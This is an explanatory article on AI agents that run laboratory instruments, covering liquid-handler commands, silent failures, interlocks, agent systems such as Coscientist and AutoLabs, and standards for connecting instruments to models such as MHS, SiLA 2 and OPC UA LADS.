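# AI agents that operate laboratory instruments: control, physical failures and evaluation

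## How a written goal becomes a movement in the laboratory

AI agents that operate laboratory instruments are language models connected through software to machines that handle real samples. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by calling a software tool, reading the result and using it to choose the next call. When the tools include a pipetting robot or a microscope, the model's text output causes the instrument to move liquid, glass or light. Chemists, biologists and materials scientists use these agents to write and run experiments. Some build them into self-driving laboratories, where software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice.

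### The machines, and what an agent adds

Much of this work happens on plates, plastic trays that typically have 96 small wells in eight lettered rows and twelve numbered columns, so that A1 is a corner well and A2 is next to it. A liquid handler is a robot that measures small volumes of liquid and moves them between tubes and wells. It carries a pipette over the work surface (the deck), pushes it into a disposable tip, draws liquid up (aspirates) and pushes it out (dispenses). A plate reader measures the light passing through or coming from each well, and researchers can use the readings to infer, for example, a concentration. Robotic arms carry plates and vials between machines. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes an operating system for automated laboratories, groups these arms with driverless vehicles under logistics.

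For decades, laboratory robots repeated fixed methods that specialists had programmed. Hamilton, a maker of large liquid handlers, tells operators in its *Microlab STAR Line Operators Manual* not to alter a method without consulting the people responsible for it. It also requires the programmer to supervise a first run with the final liquids before routine use.

An agent can write a new script from a plain-language request and revise it when a result or an error message comes back. The mechanics do not change, but the old script ran many times, which exposed its faults. When an agent writes a new method for every experiment, each method runs without the benefit of that repeated use. For the same reason, success with one model on one robot is weak evidence that another combination will work. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat the model, its surrounding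 software, its environment and the person or institution that delegates the task as a single unit of study.

### One command, layer by layer

Take a very simple instruction: move 100 microlitres (µL), about two drops, from well A1 to well A2.

The sentence leaves out most of the information a robot needs. It doesn't specify the plate, though the deck may hold several. It also omits what the liquid is, whether A2 already contains something, whether the tip must be new, and how much error is acceptable. A person at the bench would find out most of this by looking or asking.

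A protocol, meaning the written steps of an experiment in prose or code, has to settle some of it explicitly. Opentrons makes the OT-2, a comparatively cheap liquid handler that many academic laboratories use. The minimal program in Opentrons' *Python Protocol API* first declares the robot model, a plate of a named type in one slot of the deck, a rack of tips in another and a pipette on the left mount. Only then come the commands that do the work. For the transfer from A1 to A2 they amount to this:

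```
pick_up_tip()
aspirate(100, plate["A1"])
dispense(100, plate["A2"])
drop_tip()
```

Somebody has to set up the bench to match each declaration. If they put the plate in the next slot, or rotate it so that A1 is at the opposite corner, the program is still valid but the liquid goes to the wrong place. Translating prose into code can also introduce errors, even when the two appear together. The Opentrons page describes its example as a transfer from A1 to B1, but the code below dispenses into B2. Both wells exist, so the command itself doesn't look wrong.

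An agent can write a whole program and submit it, or it can issue tool calls one at a time. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given values. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Source code for AFL.automation.prepare.OT2HTTPDriver* lets an agent control the OT-2 with calls such as `transfer("2A1", "3A1", 100)`, which moves 100 µL from well A1 in slot 2 to well A1 in slot 3. Short calls leave the model less to get wrong, but they also hide more choices. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) describes a robotic system for biological experiments whose agent has 13 actions, and a request to remove liquid removes all of it if no amount is given. Opentrons' *Instruments* documents a similar default in the company's aspirate command, which fills the pipette to its maximum if no volume is given. A volume of exactly 0 also fills the pipette to its maximum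 in versions of the programming interface before 2.16, but it draws nothing in version 2.16 and later. A model that learned from a mixture of old and new examples could easily confuse the two behaviors.

The next step is the driver, the software that turns general commands into the signals a particular device accepts. PyLabRobot, an open-source library, does this for several makes of robot. To switch from a Hamilton to an Opentrons machine, a user changes the deck description and one component, the "backend", but keeps the same commands. The backend sends firmware instructions to some machines and web requests to others. The library also tracks tips and volumes so that it can catch an impossible request before the hardware receives it (Wierenga, Golas and colleagues, *PyLabRobot*, 2023). This record starts from what the user declared and updates when commands complete, so an error in a starting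 volume carries over into later volumes.

The driver and the robot's software also fill in physical values that nobody specified, such as the height of the tip above the bottom of the well, the flow rate and a small extra push of the plunger at the end. These values depend on the liquid. According to Opentrons' *liquid class definitions*, the ready-made settings for watery liquids are based on deionized water. For a volatile liquid and one combination of pipette and tip, the software interpolates between 50 µL per second for a 50 µL transfer and 200 µL per second for a 200 µL transfer, so a 100 µL transfer runs at 100 µL per second. A very viscous liquid may need a pause before it starts to flow. The original instruction does not include the information needed to choose among these cases.

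Then a motor turns, and the volume becomes something else. Ayeche, Sid and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Autonomous Liquid Handling with Browser-Based Remote Supervision and Closed-Loop Experimental Design*, make this easy to see, because they built their liquid handler, RAINBOT, from a 3D printer and an ordinary hand pipette for about US$1,400. A relay switches on a small actuator, which presses the pipette's plunger at a fixed speed, so the duration of the press sets the volume. Their calibration for the stroke time *t*, in seconds, and the volume *V*, in microlitres, is

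*t* = 0.256 + 0.098 × (*V* / 100).

A request for 100 µL becomes a stroke of 0.354 seconds. At this layer the command is only a duration, so its accuracy depends entirely on the calibration. An earlier version of the timing produced volumes that were 8 to 59 percent too large.

Ayeche and colleagues weighed ten dispenses of a nominal 100 µL and found a mean of 103.2 µL with a standard deviation of 8.2 µL. That mean includes a correction for evaporation; without it, the mean is 96.8 µL, below the target. The spread fell from about 8 percent at 100 µL to about 1 percent at 1,000 µL. Small transfers vary more because a leftover drop of 5 to 20 µL in a washed tip is a large share of 100 µL. On the second of three days, the group had to repeat four dispenses, one of which had delivered no liquid. The repeats replaced the originals, so the averages leave out the machine's worse attempts.

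An empty dispense can go unnoticed if the robot lacks the sensors to detect it. While liquid moves, Hamilton's robots can record the pressure in a pipetting channel and compare the curve with a tolerance band. According to the manual, the system does not detect blocked tips, mechanical defects or tips of the wrong type without this feature. Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) report in *AEGIS* that Hamilton and Tecan machines with such monitoring cost $100,000 to $300,000, and that Opentrons' OT-2 has neither aspiration monitoring nor liquid-level detection. Opentrons' newer robot, the Flex, can use pressure sensors to check a well for liquid, but the check returns only yes or no, and it always returns yes in a simulated run.

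The last layer is the log, which is often all that the agent can read. NIST's driver has four final states for a command: succeeded, failed, error and stopped. On a robot without sensors in the tip, "succeeded" can only mean that the machine carried out its motions. The log repeats the requested 100 µL and never records 103.2 or zero. Engineers call a fault a silent failure when the log shows no sign of it. A digital twin, a software model of the bench and its contents, can miss the same faults. RAINBOT's twin mirrors the commands that the robot received, so Ayeche and colleagues used a webcam to check the carriage's actual position separately.

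### Open and closed loops

A step runs open-loop when nothing checks its result before the next step begins, and closed-loop when a measurement can change what happens next. Setty and colleagues note that laboratories typically operate the OT-2 open-loop.

The terms cause some confusion, because researchers also call a whole laboratory "closed-loop" when the result of one experiment decides the next. Such a laboratory can still be open-loop at every pipetting step. In the colour-matching experiments of Ayeche and colleagues, an optimisation algorithm proposes a recipe of three dyes and water, a robot mixes it in units of 100 µL, a phone camera reads the colour, and the algorithm proposes another recipe. No sensor checks the individual transfers. (For speed, the group ran its main campaigns on an OT-2 with the same camera and software.)

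In the green campaign, the algorithm's best mixture came within 1.6 units of the target on a standard scale of colour difference. The recipe that had defined the target, mixed again during the campaign, missed by 3.6. Something had changed between calibration and production, perhaps the preparation, the timing or the optics, but the data do not distinguish between these causes. The algorithm compensated with one more unit of blue and one fewer of water. The outer loop was working as designed, and its result would suit someone who wanted the colour, but it would mislead someone trying to recover the original recipe.

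Loops also differ in speed. A Hamilton channel compares pressures while the liquid is moving, whereas an agent has to wait for a result, generate text and send another request. NIST's driver checks the state of an OT-2 command every quarter of a second by default, so a plunger stroke like RAINBOT's would be over after one or two checks. Stopping takes even longer. When Setty and colleagues added a camera and a fault detector to an OT-2, the robot halted 13.3 seconds after a fault on average, at the next boundary between protocol steps. A loop this slow can protect later wells, but not the one where the fault occurred, because that dispense finishes long before the robot stops.

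Designers divide the work by how quickly the system must respond. In *UniLabOS*, computers near the instruments handle time-sensitive control and the interlocks, which are limits or cut-offs that the device or its driver enforces regardless of the agent's commands. Cloud services handle scheduling and coordination between sites. If the network fails, the local computer continues with its queue. An agent is suited to the slower decisions, such as choosing a reaction temperature, which a controller in the heater then maintains.

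### From robot scientists to Coscientist and ChemCrow

Software chose experiments for robots well before language models could. In 2009 Ross King's group in Britain described Adam, a "robot scientist" that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and grew yeast to test them. Leroy Cronin's group coupled an organic synthesis robot to machine learning in 2018 and later developed a programming language for chemical synthesis. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026), a paper on a laboratory agent, cites both projects. In 2020 a mobile robot chemist moved around a laboratory to weigh solids and test catalysts. For all of these systems, somebody still had to set up the problem in a form the system could use.

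Two systems built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, became the first well-known examples of the language-model approach. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) presented one of them in April. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* that December, described the system under the name Coscientist. GPT-4 planned the work through four commands: search the web, run Python code, search documentation and run an experiment.

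On a real OT-2, Coscientist first dispensed coloured patterns into plates from one-line requests. It then used a plate reader to identify which wells held red, yellow and blue dye, though it needed a prompt to use the way colours absorb light. The hardest task was running two palladium-catalysed reactions, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings, with the reagents on a plate. The system looked up conditions, chose reagents, calculated volumes and wrote the robot's program.

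That program had to operate a heater–shaker module that Opentrons had released after GPT-4's training data ended, and the first version used a wrong method name for it. To fix it, GPT-4 searched the OT-2 documentation. Boiko and colleagues had converted each section into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The software converted the model's query in the same way and returned the nearest sections, which GPT-4 used to rewrite the program. The new version ran, and gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its components, showed the intended product of both reactions. People moved the plates by hand but made no decisions during the experiment.

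In another test in the *Nature* paper, Coscientist wrote valid code for a commercial cloud laboratory to analyse a caffeine sample. The laboratory ran the code, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. A wrong method name can stop a program and produce an error message that the model can use, but searching the manual could not help with a bubble in the liquid. Boiko and colleagues took the problem as a reason to develop automated quality control.

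ChemCrow gave GPT-4 a set of 18 chemistry tools. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes the cycle: the model writes down its reasoning, names a tool and an input, pauses while the software runs the tool, and continues from the result. ChemCrow made an insect repellent and three known catalysts through RoboRXN, IBM's remotely operated synthesis platform. When the platform's validation rejected a procedure, for example because it used too little solvent, the agent revised it until it passed. Bran and colleagues concede that a person with the same tools would probably have got the same result, so the experiment is better evidence that the connection between the model and the platform worked than that the model had unusual chemical skill.

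By mid-2026, robots in a Berkeley laboratory were working through the night and alerting a graduate student when something jammed, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* The article also describes a campaign of more than 36,000 reactions in which an OpenAI agent worked with Ginkgo Bioworks' robots. In August 2026, Anthropic previewed the Model Hardware Standard, a common driver layer. According to Zhu and Cai, agents could use it to discover and operate many kinds of programmable devices.

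## Connecting instruments to an agent

Before an agent can send a command to a machine, someone has to write the software that connects them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimates that laboratories and factories typically need weeks or months to set up and integrate their hardware, because most devices do not communicate with each other and specialists have to build each link.

### Why integration takes so long

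Instrument manufacturers tend to design their own programming interfaces. A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory at Berkeley, has 28 devices of 16 types, and its developers had to write adapters by hand for several communication methods. *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites A-Lab as an example in arguing for a common protocol between agents and instruments. If every agent needs its own link to every instrument, *n* agents and *m* instruments require *n* × *m* links, whereas a common protocol requires *n* + *m*. Four agents and A-Lab's 28 devices would therefore need 112 links without a common protocol and 32 with one. A laboratory with one agent saves no links (28 without the protocol, 29 with it), so the benefit comes mostly from sharing adapters between laboratories.

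Instruments in the same experiment also have to work with each other. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, quotes Arco Bast, a scientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, as saying that even a camera and a microscope stage needed a custom integration and that a complicated experiment could take weeks. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early projects by the IT company noze, reports that Bast's colleague Virginie Ruetten had a microscope that depended on seven programs from different vendors, which she had to start in a fixed order. Such requirements are common where one program waits for a signal or connection from another, and an agent that restarts a single crashed program can break the others.

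Some instruments have no programming interface, only a screen with buttons to click. A pilot project at Carnegie Mellon University had to combine a plate reader of this kind with a robotic arm that read commands from files in a folder and a liquid handler that could be controlled only through a Windows scripting method.

Much of the information needed to connect an instrument to an agent isn't in software. An engineer may know that an arm is too heavy to stop quickly, or that a lid sticks, and never have written it down. Whoever connects the instrument has to find that engineer and ask.

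The connection work may also have to be repeated, because a firmware update or a change of supplier can break a working link. Automation managers at Roche, Bayer, Novo Nordisk and other organisations call this recurring burden a "fragmentation tax". UniteLabs reports in *End Times Are Nigh for the ‘Fragmentation Tax’* (2026) that in July 2026 they signed a letter of intent to require open interfaces on new instruments by 2027. UniteLabs sells software for connecting instruments, so it has an interest in that demand.

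### Ways to reach an instrument

The most direct way to connect an instrument to an agent is through the vendor's own programming interface. It usually gives access to more of the instrument's functions than software built on top of it, but code for one product rarely works on another. The agent also depends on the vendor's documentation. For example, Coscientist searched the Opentrons manual to correct a method name.

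An open library, such as PyLabRobot for liquid handlers, provides one set of commands for many products. At NSLS-II, a synchrotron at Brookhaven National Laboratory, 26 of the 28 experimental stations use Bluesky and Ophyd, Python libraries that provide a uniform interface to motors and detectors. A library is useful for an instrument only if someone has written and maintained a driver for it.

With a shared standard, the instrument or an adapter attached to it provides a common interface that any compliant program can use. This arrangement requires the least work if manufacturers adopt the standard. Until they do, laboratories write the adapters themselves.

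The last resort is to operate the instrument's software through its screen. The agent, or a script, takes a screenshot, finds the right button and clicks it. This needs no help from the manufacturer, but a moved window or an unexpected dialog box can send the click to the wrong place, and the only way to check the result is to take another screenshot. It is safer to script the sequence of clicks once, test it, and give the agent a single command such as "read plate" than to have the model work out where to click on every run.

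For one robot with a well-documented interface, the vendor's route is probably the quickest. A standard becomes more attractive as the number of products grows, especially when other laboratories own the same products and can share their drivers.

### How the Model Hardware Standard works

Anthropic announced the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) on 27 August 2026. The standard grew out of a collaboration with Janelia and specifies a driver that can work with any device that has a programmable interface. Anthropic describes it as model-agnostic, so agents built on other companies' models should be able to use it.

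The driver presents a device through simple commands, chiefly "read" and "write". Reading might return a temperature, and writing might set one.

Each driver also makes its device discoverable in a standard format, so an agent or another instrument can find it on a network without a separate translator for each pair.

The device's owner then adds information that used to be in manuals or in somebody's head, either by writing it into the driver as tags in ordinary language or by answering questions from an agent that fills in the tags. Anthropic's example is the weight of a robotic arm, which matters for moving it safely but may not appear anywhere in the code.

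The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what a user can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. An agent new to the device reads this file before operating it.

The agent can then control the device by three routes:

- **Model Context Protocol (MCP).** Anthropic introduced this open standard for connecting models to software in November 2024 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. A server program publishes a list of tools, each with a description in words and a definition of the values it accepts. The application running the model shows it the list, forwards its tool calls to the server and returns the results.
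- **Command line.** The agent enters commands as text in a terminal, as a programmer would.
- **Code files.** The agent writes a program that chains commands from one or more devices. The program then runs without the model having to reason at each step.

With the first two routes, the model can notice trouble between calls. A code file runs faster but catches only the problems its author thought to check for. Anthropic observed Claude use both approaches on a laser. Claude adjusted the laser, looked at the beam through a camera and repeated this, then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command. QuEra, a quantum computing company, likewise ended its pilot with a laser-recovery script that runs without a model.

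Laboratories used MCP before they used MHS. *Interoperable Natural Language Interfaces for Self-Driving Labs via Model Context Protocol* (2025) combined MCP with an existing layer of laboratory software so that users could operate a self-driving laboratory in ordinary language. But Zhu and colleagues note that an MCP tool definition has no dedicated field for a hazard class, a calibration date or a reservation. A developer can include this information in the tool's description, but there it is only advice to the model.

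An MHS driver can also enforce a limit or only supply a warning. A maximum laser power that the driver enforces is an interlock, so it holds even when the model misunderstands its task. A tag warning that a dye fades under strong light works only if the model reads it and acts on it. One example of enforcement is the MHS driver that MBF Bioscience, which makes the microscope software ScanImage, is testing but has not yet released to customers. The driver validates the whole configuration before the microscope can start acquiring images, permits changes to only a short list of settings during a run, and sends an emergency stop straight to the hardware instead of queuing it behind other commands.

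A reference file is only as good as the information put into it. Zhu and colleagues note that a laboratory using their protocol could overstate an instrument's physical limits, and a valid digital signature would prove only who had made the mistake. Even an accurate list of limits leaves out some of what an agent needs to know. Anthropic claims that the file gives an agent everything it needs to operate a device, but it reports in the same announcement that researchers at Genentech had to explain to Claude that certain errors came from foam in the samples, not from software.

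As of 20 November 2026, Anthropic's page still described MHS as a research preview, available by application, with an open-source release to follow. When noze looked on 29 August, it found no public text of the standard, licence, written security model or conformance suite (tests of whether a driver complies with the standard). Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* adds that Anthropic had not said who would govern the standard. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Jonah Cool told Fortune the company wants to help scientists avoid dependence on one vendor. How far MHS can reduce that dependence depends partly on its licence and governance.

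### The microscope at Janelia and the instruments in Washington

Ruetten uses a microscope to image zebrafish in her research on how sleep helps the body recover from stress. The microscope's seven programs had no shared interface. The detectors ran in MATLAB, while the cameras used other software. Connecting each pair of programs directly can take up to 21 links.

MHS replaced this arrangement with one shared state, a dictionary of names and current values held in memory that any program can attach to and read. A program that needs the stage's position looks it up there instead of communicating with the stage's own software. Each new device therefore needs only one connection, to the dictionary, however many devices are already present. Ruetten reports that adding a camera used to take several days and now takes minutes. Bast, who works in another Janelia laboratory, developed the shared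 dictionary, which later became the starting point for MHS.

A weakness of this design is that the shared dictionary keeps the last value each program wrote, even if that value is out of date. If the stage's software freezes, its last position can remain in memory and look current, so every value needs a time stamp and every program needs a rule for how old a value may be.

Zihao Song, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, connected six instruments in under a week, including the time to write their drivers. The laboratory had spent weeks on earlier attempts at automation before giving up on them, according to the blog essay *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* (2026). Song says automation is needed because a computer can design a protein for about one cent, but testing one at the bench costs roughly $100 and takes a week of labour.

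Song built a dashboard for watching the instruments remotely and a system that passes plates between a robotic arm and a liquid handler without collisions. In a third project, the agent supervises quantitative PCR, which copies a piece of DNA through cycles of heating and cooling and measures the amount as it grows. In Anthropic's summary, the agent halts the reaction at the right moment. According to the fuller account in the essay, the agent recognises the pattern in the curve and asks the researcher whether to stop. It ends the cycling and holds the sample at 4 °C only if the researcher says yes. Any estimate of how much human attention the system saves should account for this approval step.

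Both cases suggest a large saving of time, but they don't show what caused it. Coding agents have become good at writing drivers, with or without a standard, and Anthropic gives no comparison with the same model connecting the same instruments without MHS. The participants also chose to join an early trial and had support from the company running it. Anthropic says integration now takes "hours or minutes", which fits the extra camera at Janelia better than the week Song's integration took.

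### What SiLA 2 and OPC UA LADS already provide

Laboratories had open standards for connecting instruments well before MHS. One of them, SiLA 2, dates from 2018, and its developers still maintain it. A SiLA 2 instrument runs a server that announces itself on the local network and publishes its "features", which are groups of commands and readable properties. UniteLabs' *SiLA* explains that every command and property has a machine-readable definition, so a program can look up the type of value each one takes or returns.

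Those definitions can include physical limits. UniteLabs' *SiLA data types* lists constraints on a number's minimum, maximum, permitted values and unit, and the company's software checks a user's values against them before submission. For example, a heater's maker could limit the temperature to between 20 and 95 °C, and the software would reject 120 °C. Developers also give each value a name and description, which a language model can read.

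The OPC Foundation and two German industry associations, Spectaris and VDMA, released OPC UA LADS, the Laboratory and Analytical Device Standard, in January 2024. It extends OPC UA, a widely used standard for exchanging data in industrial automation. LADS describes both an instrument's hardware and its functions. In the functional description, a "functional unit" groups the sensors, controllers and timers that together achieve some outcome. The unit reports its current state, and it can also store program templates, run programs and keep their results.

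LADS uses the same building blocks for every type of instrument. Its developers thought that separate models for each type would become unmanageable because laboratory equipment is so varied and changes quickly. But a general model carries less scientific meaning. The OPC Foundation lists links to scientific dictionaries, and a way to represent samples and consumables, only as possible topics for later parts of the standard.

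Zhu and colleagues make the most detailed case that SiLA 2 and LADS fall short for agents, though they are promoting a competing proposal, LAP, which has no implementation yet. They argue that both standards assume a conventional program whose commands are decided in advance, whereas an agent starts from a goal and has to work out at run time what an instrument can do and whether an action is safe. They find no way in SiLA 2 to express physical safety limits or hazard classes for each capability, to reserve an instrument, or to report the uncertainty of a result. They also argue that LADS relies on templates and cannot compose new procedures during a run.

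Part of this criticism goes too far. SiLA 2's minimum and maximum constraints can express a physical limit if the limit is a fixed number. A limit that depends on the sample is harder to express, because the same block may heat water safely to 90 °C and ruin an enzyme at 60 °C. For reservation, SiLA's standard features include an optional lock that gives one client exclusive use of a server. The OPC Foundation's device model, on which LADS builds, also has a locking function.

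UniteLabs, a core maintainer of SiLA 2, answers the criticism of rigidity by pointing out that a client can read an instrument's features, constraints and units and configure itself to match. This allows an agent to use an unfamiliar device, but the agent won't get a hazard class or a warning that an action is irreversible unless the developer included one. UniteLabs also says that the metadata makes a result traceable to its instrument, which is useful but is not an estimate of uncertainty. With LADS, an agent could presumably compose a procedure itself and use the standard to run each step. The OPC Foundation is adapting its specifications for AI agents, and Holger Kenn, who leads its AI working group, says that such systems must be at least as correct and reliable as existing engineering methods.

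The remaining difference is fairly narrow. The owner gives MHS physical facts in ordinary language, and MHS turns them into a file meant for a model, while the older standards leave much of that to the developer. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* concludes that the public evidence does not establish an advantage for MHS over the older standards, which seems right while the MHS specification is unavailable.

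Adoption may matter more to a buyer than any of these features. Berger surveyed manufacturers at a 2024 trade fair for a master's thesis with Roche, *Assessment and pilot lab automation solution for pRED Building 12*, and found that support for SiLA 2 was growing while LADS was less established. Berger connected a balance, a pH meter and a robotic arm through SiLA 2, but found no LADS reference implementation in Python and so tested a basic OPC UA server instead. Berger also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to translate instrument commands into SiLA format, which showed promise but still needed manual oversight. Berger recommends SiLA 2 as the main standard for a Roche building due to open in 2029.

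A laboratory can change this choice later. MHS is supposed to work with any programmable interface, so a laboratory should be able to build an MHS driver on top of a SiLA 2 server. An instrument with an open, documented interface keeps that option available.

### A sample description for a heater

The invented example below describes a heated block that has a lid and holds a 96-well plate. It does not follow the format of any of these standards.

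```
device: heater-1

write: set_block_temperature
  unit: degrees Celsius
  device range: 20 to 95
  rate limit: 3 degrees per minute, up or down
  sample maximum: entered for each run; no heating until entered

read: block_temperature
  unit: degrees Celsius
  method: sensor inside the block
  cost to sample: none

read: sample_temperature
  unit: degrees Celsius
  method: opens the lid, lowers a probe into well H12
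  cost to sample: lid open for 20 seconds; contents of H12 lost
  limit: 3 readings per run

override:
  agent: none
  named operator: sample maximum, number of probe readings
  nobody, by software: thermal cut-off at 100 degrees
```

Both temperature commands are reads that return degrees Celsius. An agent that knew only their names would probably choose `sample_temperature`, because the experiment is about the sample. Suppose the agent heats the plate from 25 to 85 °C at 3 °C per minute, which takes 20 minutes, and checks the sample once a minute. Each check opens the lid for 20 seconds, so the lid is open for 400 seconds in total, a third of the heating time. Each opening cools the plate, which changes the temperature the agent is trying to measure, and lets liquid evaporate from every well, fastest from those with small volumes.

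*Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* argues that a laboratory should classify a command by its physical effect rather than its label. Looking at data that an instrument already produces is different from starting a measurement that uses up material or exposes a specimen. Taking a microscope image also affects the sample, because it requires light, and too much light bleaches the fluorescent dye. Ruetten values the laser-power limits in MHS for this reason. If a laboratory assumed that only writes can do harm and let an agent perform every read without approval, such measurements would be unguarded.

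The heater's driver should count the probe readings and reject the fourth, because an instruction to use the probe sparingly would not be enough. The agent can still follow the heating through the block's sensor and save the probe for when the block reaches its target temperature, although the block and the liquid may differ by a few degrees.

The override section separates the sample maximum from the cut-off because they protect different things. An operator who knows that a particular sample tolerates more heat can raise its maximum, within the device's range and with a name in the record. The cut-off protects the equipment and the people near it, so it belongs in the hardware, where neither the agent nor the operator can change it with a command. The sample maximum is deliberately left blank because a default of 95 °C, though more convenient, would allow heating that destroys an enzyme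 if somebody forgot to declare its limit.

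## Turning an experimental goal into machine instructions

Scientists usually start from a goal, such as finding out how the amount of ammonia affects a reaction's yield, but an instrument needs volumes, wells, temperatures and an order of steps. Agents translate the goal into these instructions in four main ways, which differ in how much the model writes itself and where its mistakes show up.

### Four ways to produce instructions

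The most restricted method is to have the model fill in values for routines that engineers have already written and tested. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols into Robotic Laboratory* (2026), GPT-5 extracts volumes, speeds, times and wavelengths from a written protocol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks them for completeness and consistency, and fixed rules turn the result into commands for individual wells. The system ran a one-sentence dispensing request and a protein measurement on a real robot, and both passed the check at the first attempt. This method prevents the agent from inventing commands, but also from requesting anything the routines leave out, such as tilting a plate to collect the last of the liquid. The agent's typical mistake is a wrong value. If the value is within the permitted range, no error message appears, and the researcher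 may discover the mistake only from the result.

An agent that writes a whole script can use loops, conditions and every function in the robot's programming interface, but the script, like the code files in MHS, can respond only to events its author planned for. *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (2023) describes an early example for the OT-2. GPT-4 wrote a script, Opentrons' simulator ran it, and the software sent any error message back to the model for another attempt. This process catches syntax errors and undefined names, but a script can run without errors in the simulator and still put the right volume in the wrong well. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a later benchmark in which agents write an OT-2 script for joining pieces of DNA. The benchmark's developers supply the reagent kit's manual because the agents kept looking for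 it online and couldn't download it.

An agent can instead issue one tool call at a time and read each result before choosing the next call. This suits work in which one measurement determines the next. NVIDIA's open-source blueprint for calibrating quantum processors presents each calibration experiment to a model as a tool. According to *Vibe Calibration* (2026), the blueprint's public release as of May 2026 included instructions for planning, running and retrying experiments, but left the model to decide which parameters to use and when a result was good enough. The paper describes a system for a 112-qubit processor in which written "skills" contain the knowledge needed for these decisions.

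An agent that works through tool calls can't take an action that is missing from its list of tools, or control timing more finely than the gap between calls. If a reaction must stop after three seconds, the tool itself has to time the stop. Mistakes also appear during the run, when earlier steps may have used up the sample. Nobody can review the full procedure beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. Some systems avoid this by using tool calls only for planning. The agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* calls tools to read the specifications of available tasks and assembles a protocol, which the laboratory's scheduling software validates before anything runs.

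Finally, an agent can direct a vision-language-action policy, a model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. If the agent writes "put the tube in the rack", the policy works out how to move the arm. This allows a robot to pick up a tube that isn't at a programmed position. But an instruction to move "gently" doesn't specify a force, and a policy that learned to pour can't guarantee that it will dispense 100 µL. Nobody can check a list of movements in advance either, so a mistake may not be noticed until the robot misses its grip or tilts a tube. *AutoBio* (Lan et al., 2026) tested such policies on simulated biology tasks and found significant gaps in precision, visual reasoning and instruction following.

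### How AutoLabs designs an experiment

Many systems combine these approaches. In AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, a language model writes the steps of an experiment in a restricted format, and ordinary code converts them into a file for Big Kahuna, an Unchained Labs robotic workstation that mixes, heats, stirs and filters samples. Designing an experiment for Big Kahuna can take weeks of discussion between a scientist and an engineer, according to PNNL's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026).

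The user talks to a supervisor agent, which delegates to five sub-agents. They clarify the request, calculate chemical amounts, assign chemicals to vials, identify heating and stirring steps, and put the final steps in order. Gihan Panapitiya, the lead developer, told R&D World that the team's original single agent lost track of its instructions as conversations grew longer, whereas each sub-agent starts a task with its own instructions.

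The calculating sub-agent has four Python functions for stoichiometry, which is working out how much of each chemical a reaction needs. They convert a mass to a volume, convert moles to a volume, find the concentration of a percentage solution, and calculate the amounts of two chemicals in a mixture. One test experiment needs acetic acid and an alcohol in equal proportions, at a combined 4 moles per litre in 2 mL. The last function assigns 2 moles per litre to each, multiplies by the volume to get 4 millimoles of each, and converts that to about 240 mg or 229 µL of acetic acid.

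The arithmetic is reliable because ordinary code performs it, but the inputs are less certain. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) attributes the molecular weights to the PubChem database in one place and to a language model in another. The densities come from a language model, and any error in a density causes an error in the calculated volume.

The model writes each step as an addition, a setting or a transfer, and fixed rules then convert the steps into the hardware file. Panapitiya and colleagues used rules for this because they found that rules could write these long, regular files without mistakes, while a model would cost more and might introduce errors. The rules still don't guarantee a suitable procedure. The model receives the instrument's limits through plain-language instructions rather than a formal schema, and the researchers acknowledge that it may break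 those limits. A person has to review the steps before execution.

Before that review, AutoLabs can check its own work in two ways. A guided self-check runs seven prompts in sequence, each about one kind of mistake, such as inconsistent units, missing waiting times or the wrong plate. An unguided self-check gives the model the whole procedure and conversation and asks it to find any mistakes. The unguided check repeats until the model finds nothing to correct, up to a maximum of five times.

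### What the AutoLabs tests measured

Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 configurations of AutoLabs, running each one ten times on five experiments. The configurations had one agent or several, with or without the calculation tools and self-checks. Some used GPT-4o, some used o3-mini (a model trained to reason step by step), and some used o3-mini only for the sub-agent that clarifies the request. During the tests, software answered every question from the agent with "Please use your best judgment and proceed", so the agent had to guess at anything the request left out.

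| Experiment | Steps in the expert's procedure | Did the final version's files load? | Run on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Calibration samples of naphthalene | 6 | Always | Yes |
| 2. Electrolyte solutions | 11 | Always | Yes |
| 3. Synthesis on one plate | 17 | Always | Not reported |
| 4. Synthesis on two plates | 21 | Always | Not reported |
| 5. Timed synthesis on two plates | 15 | Occasional problems | Not reported |

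The main score, F1, compares the agent's steps with an expert's. Precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's steps that also appear in the expert's procedure, and recall (*R*) is the share of the expert's steps that the agent produced. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 equals 1 only if the agent produces every step and adds none. Suppose the expert's procedure has 17 steps, as in Experiment 3. An agent that omits one step scores 0.97, and so does an agent that includes all 17 but adds an unnecessary one. Forgetting a reactant therefore lowers the score about as much as splitting the water into two harmless additions. F1 also ignores amounts, so a step that adds ten times too much acid counts as correct.

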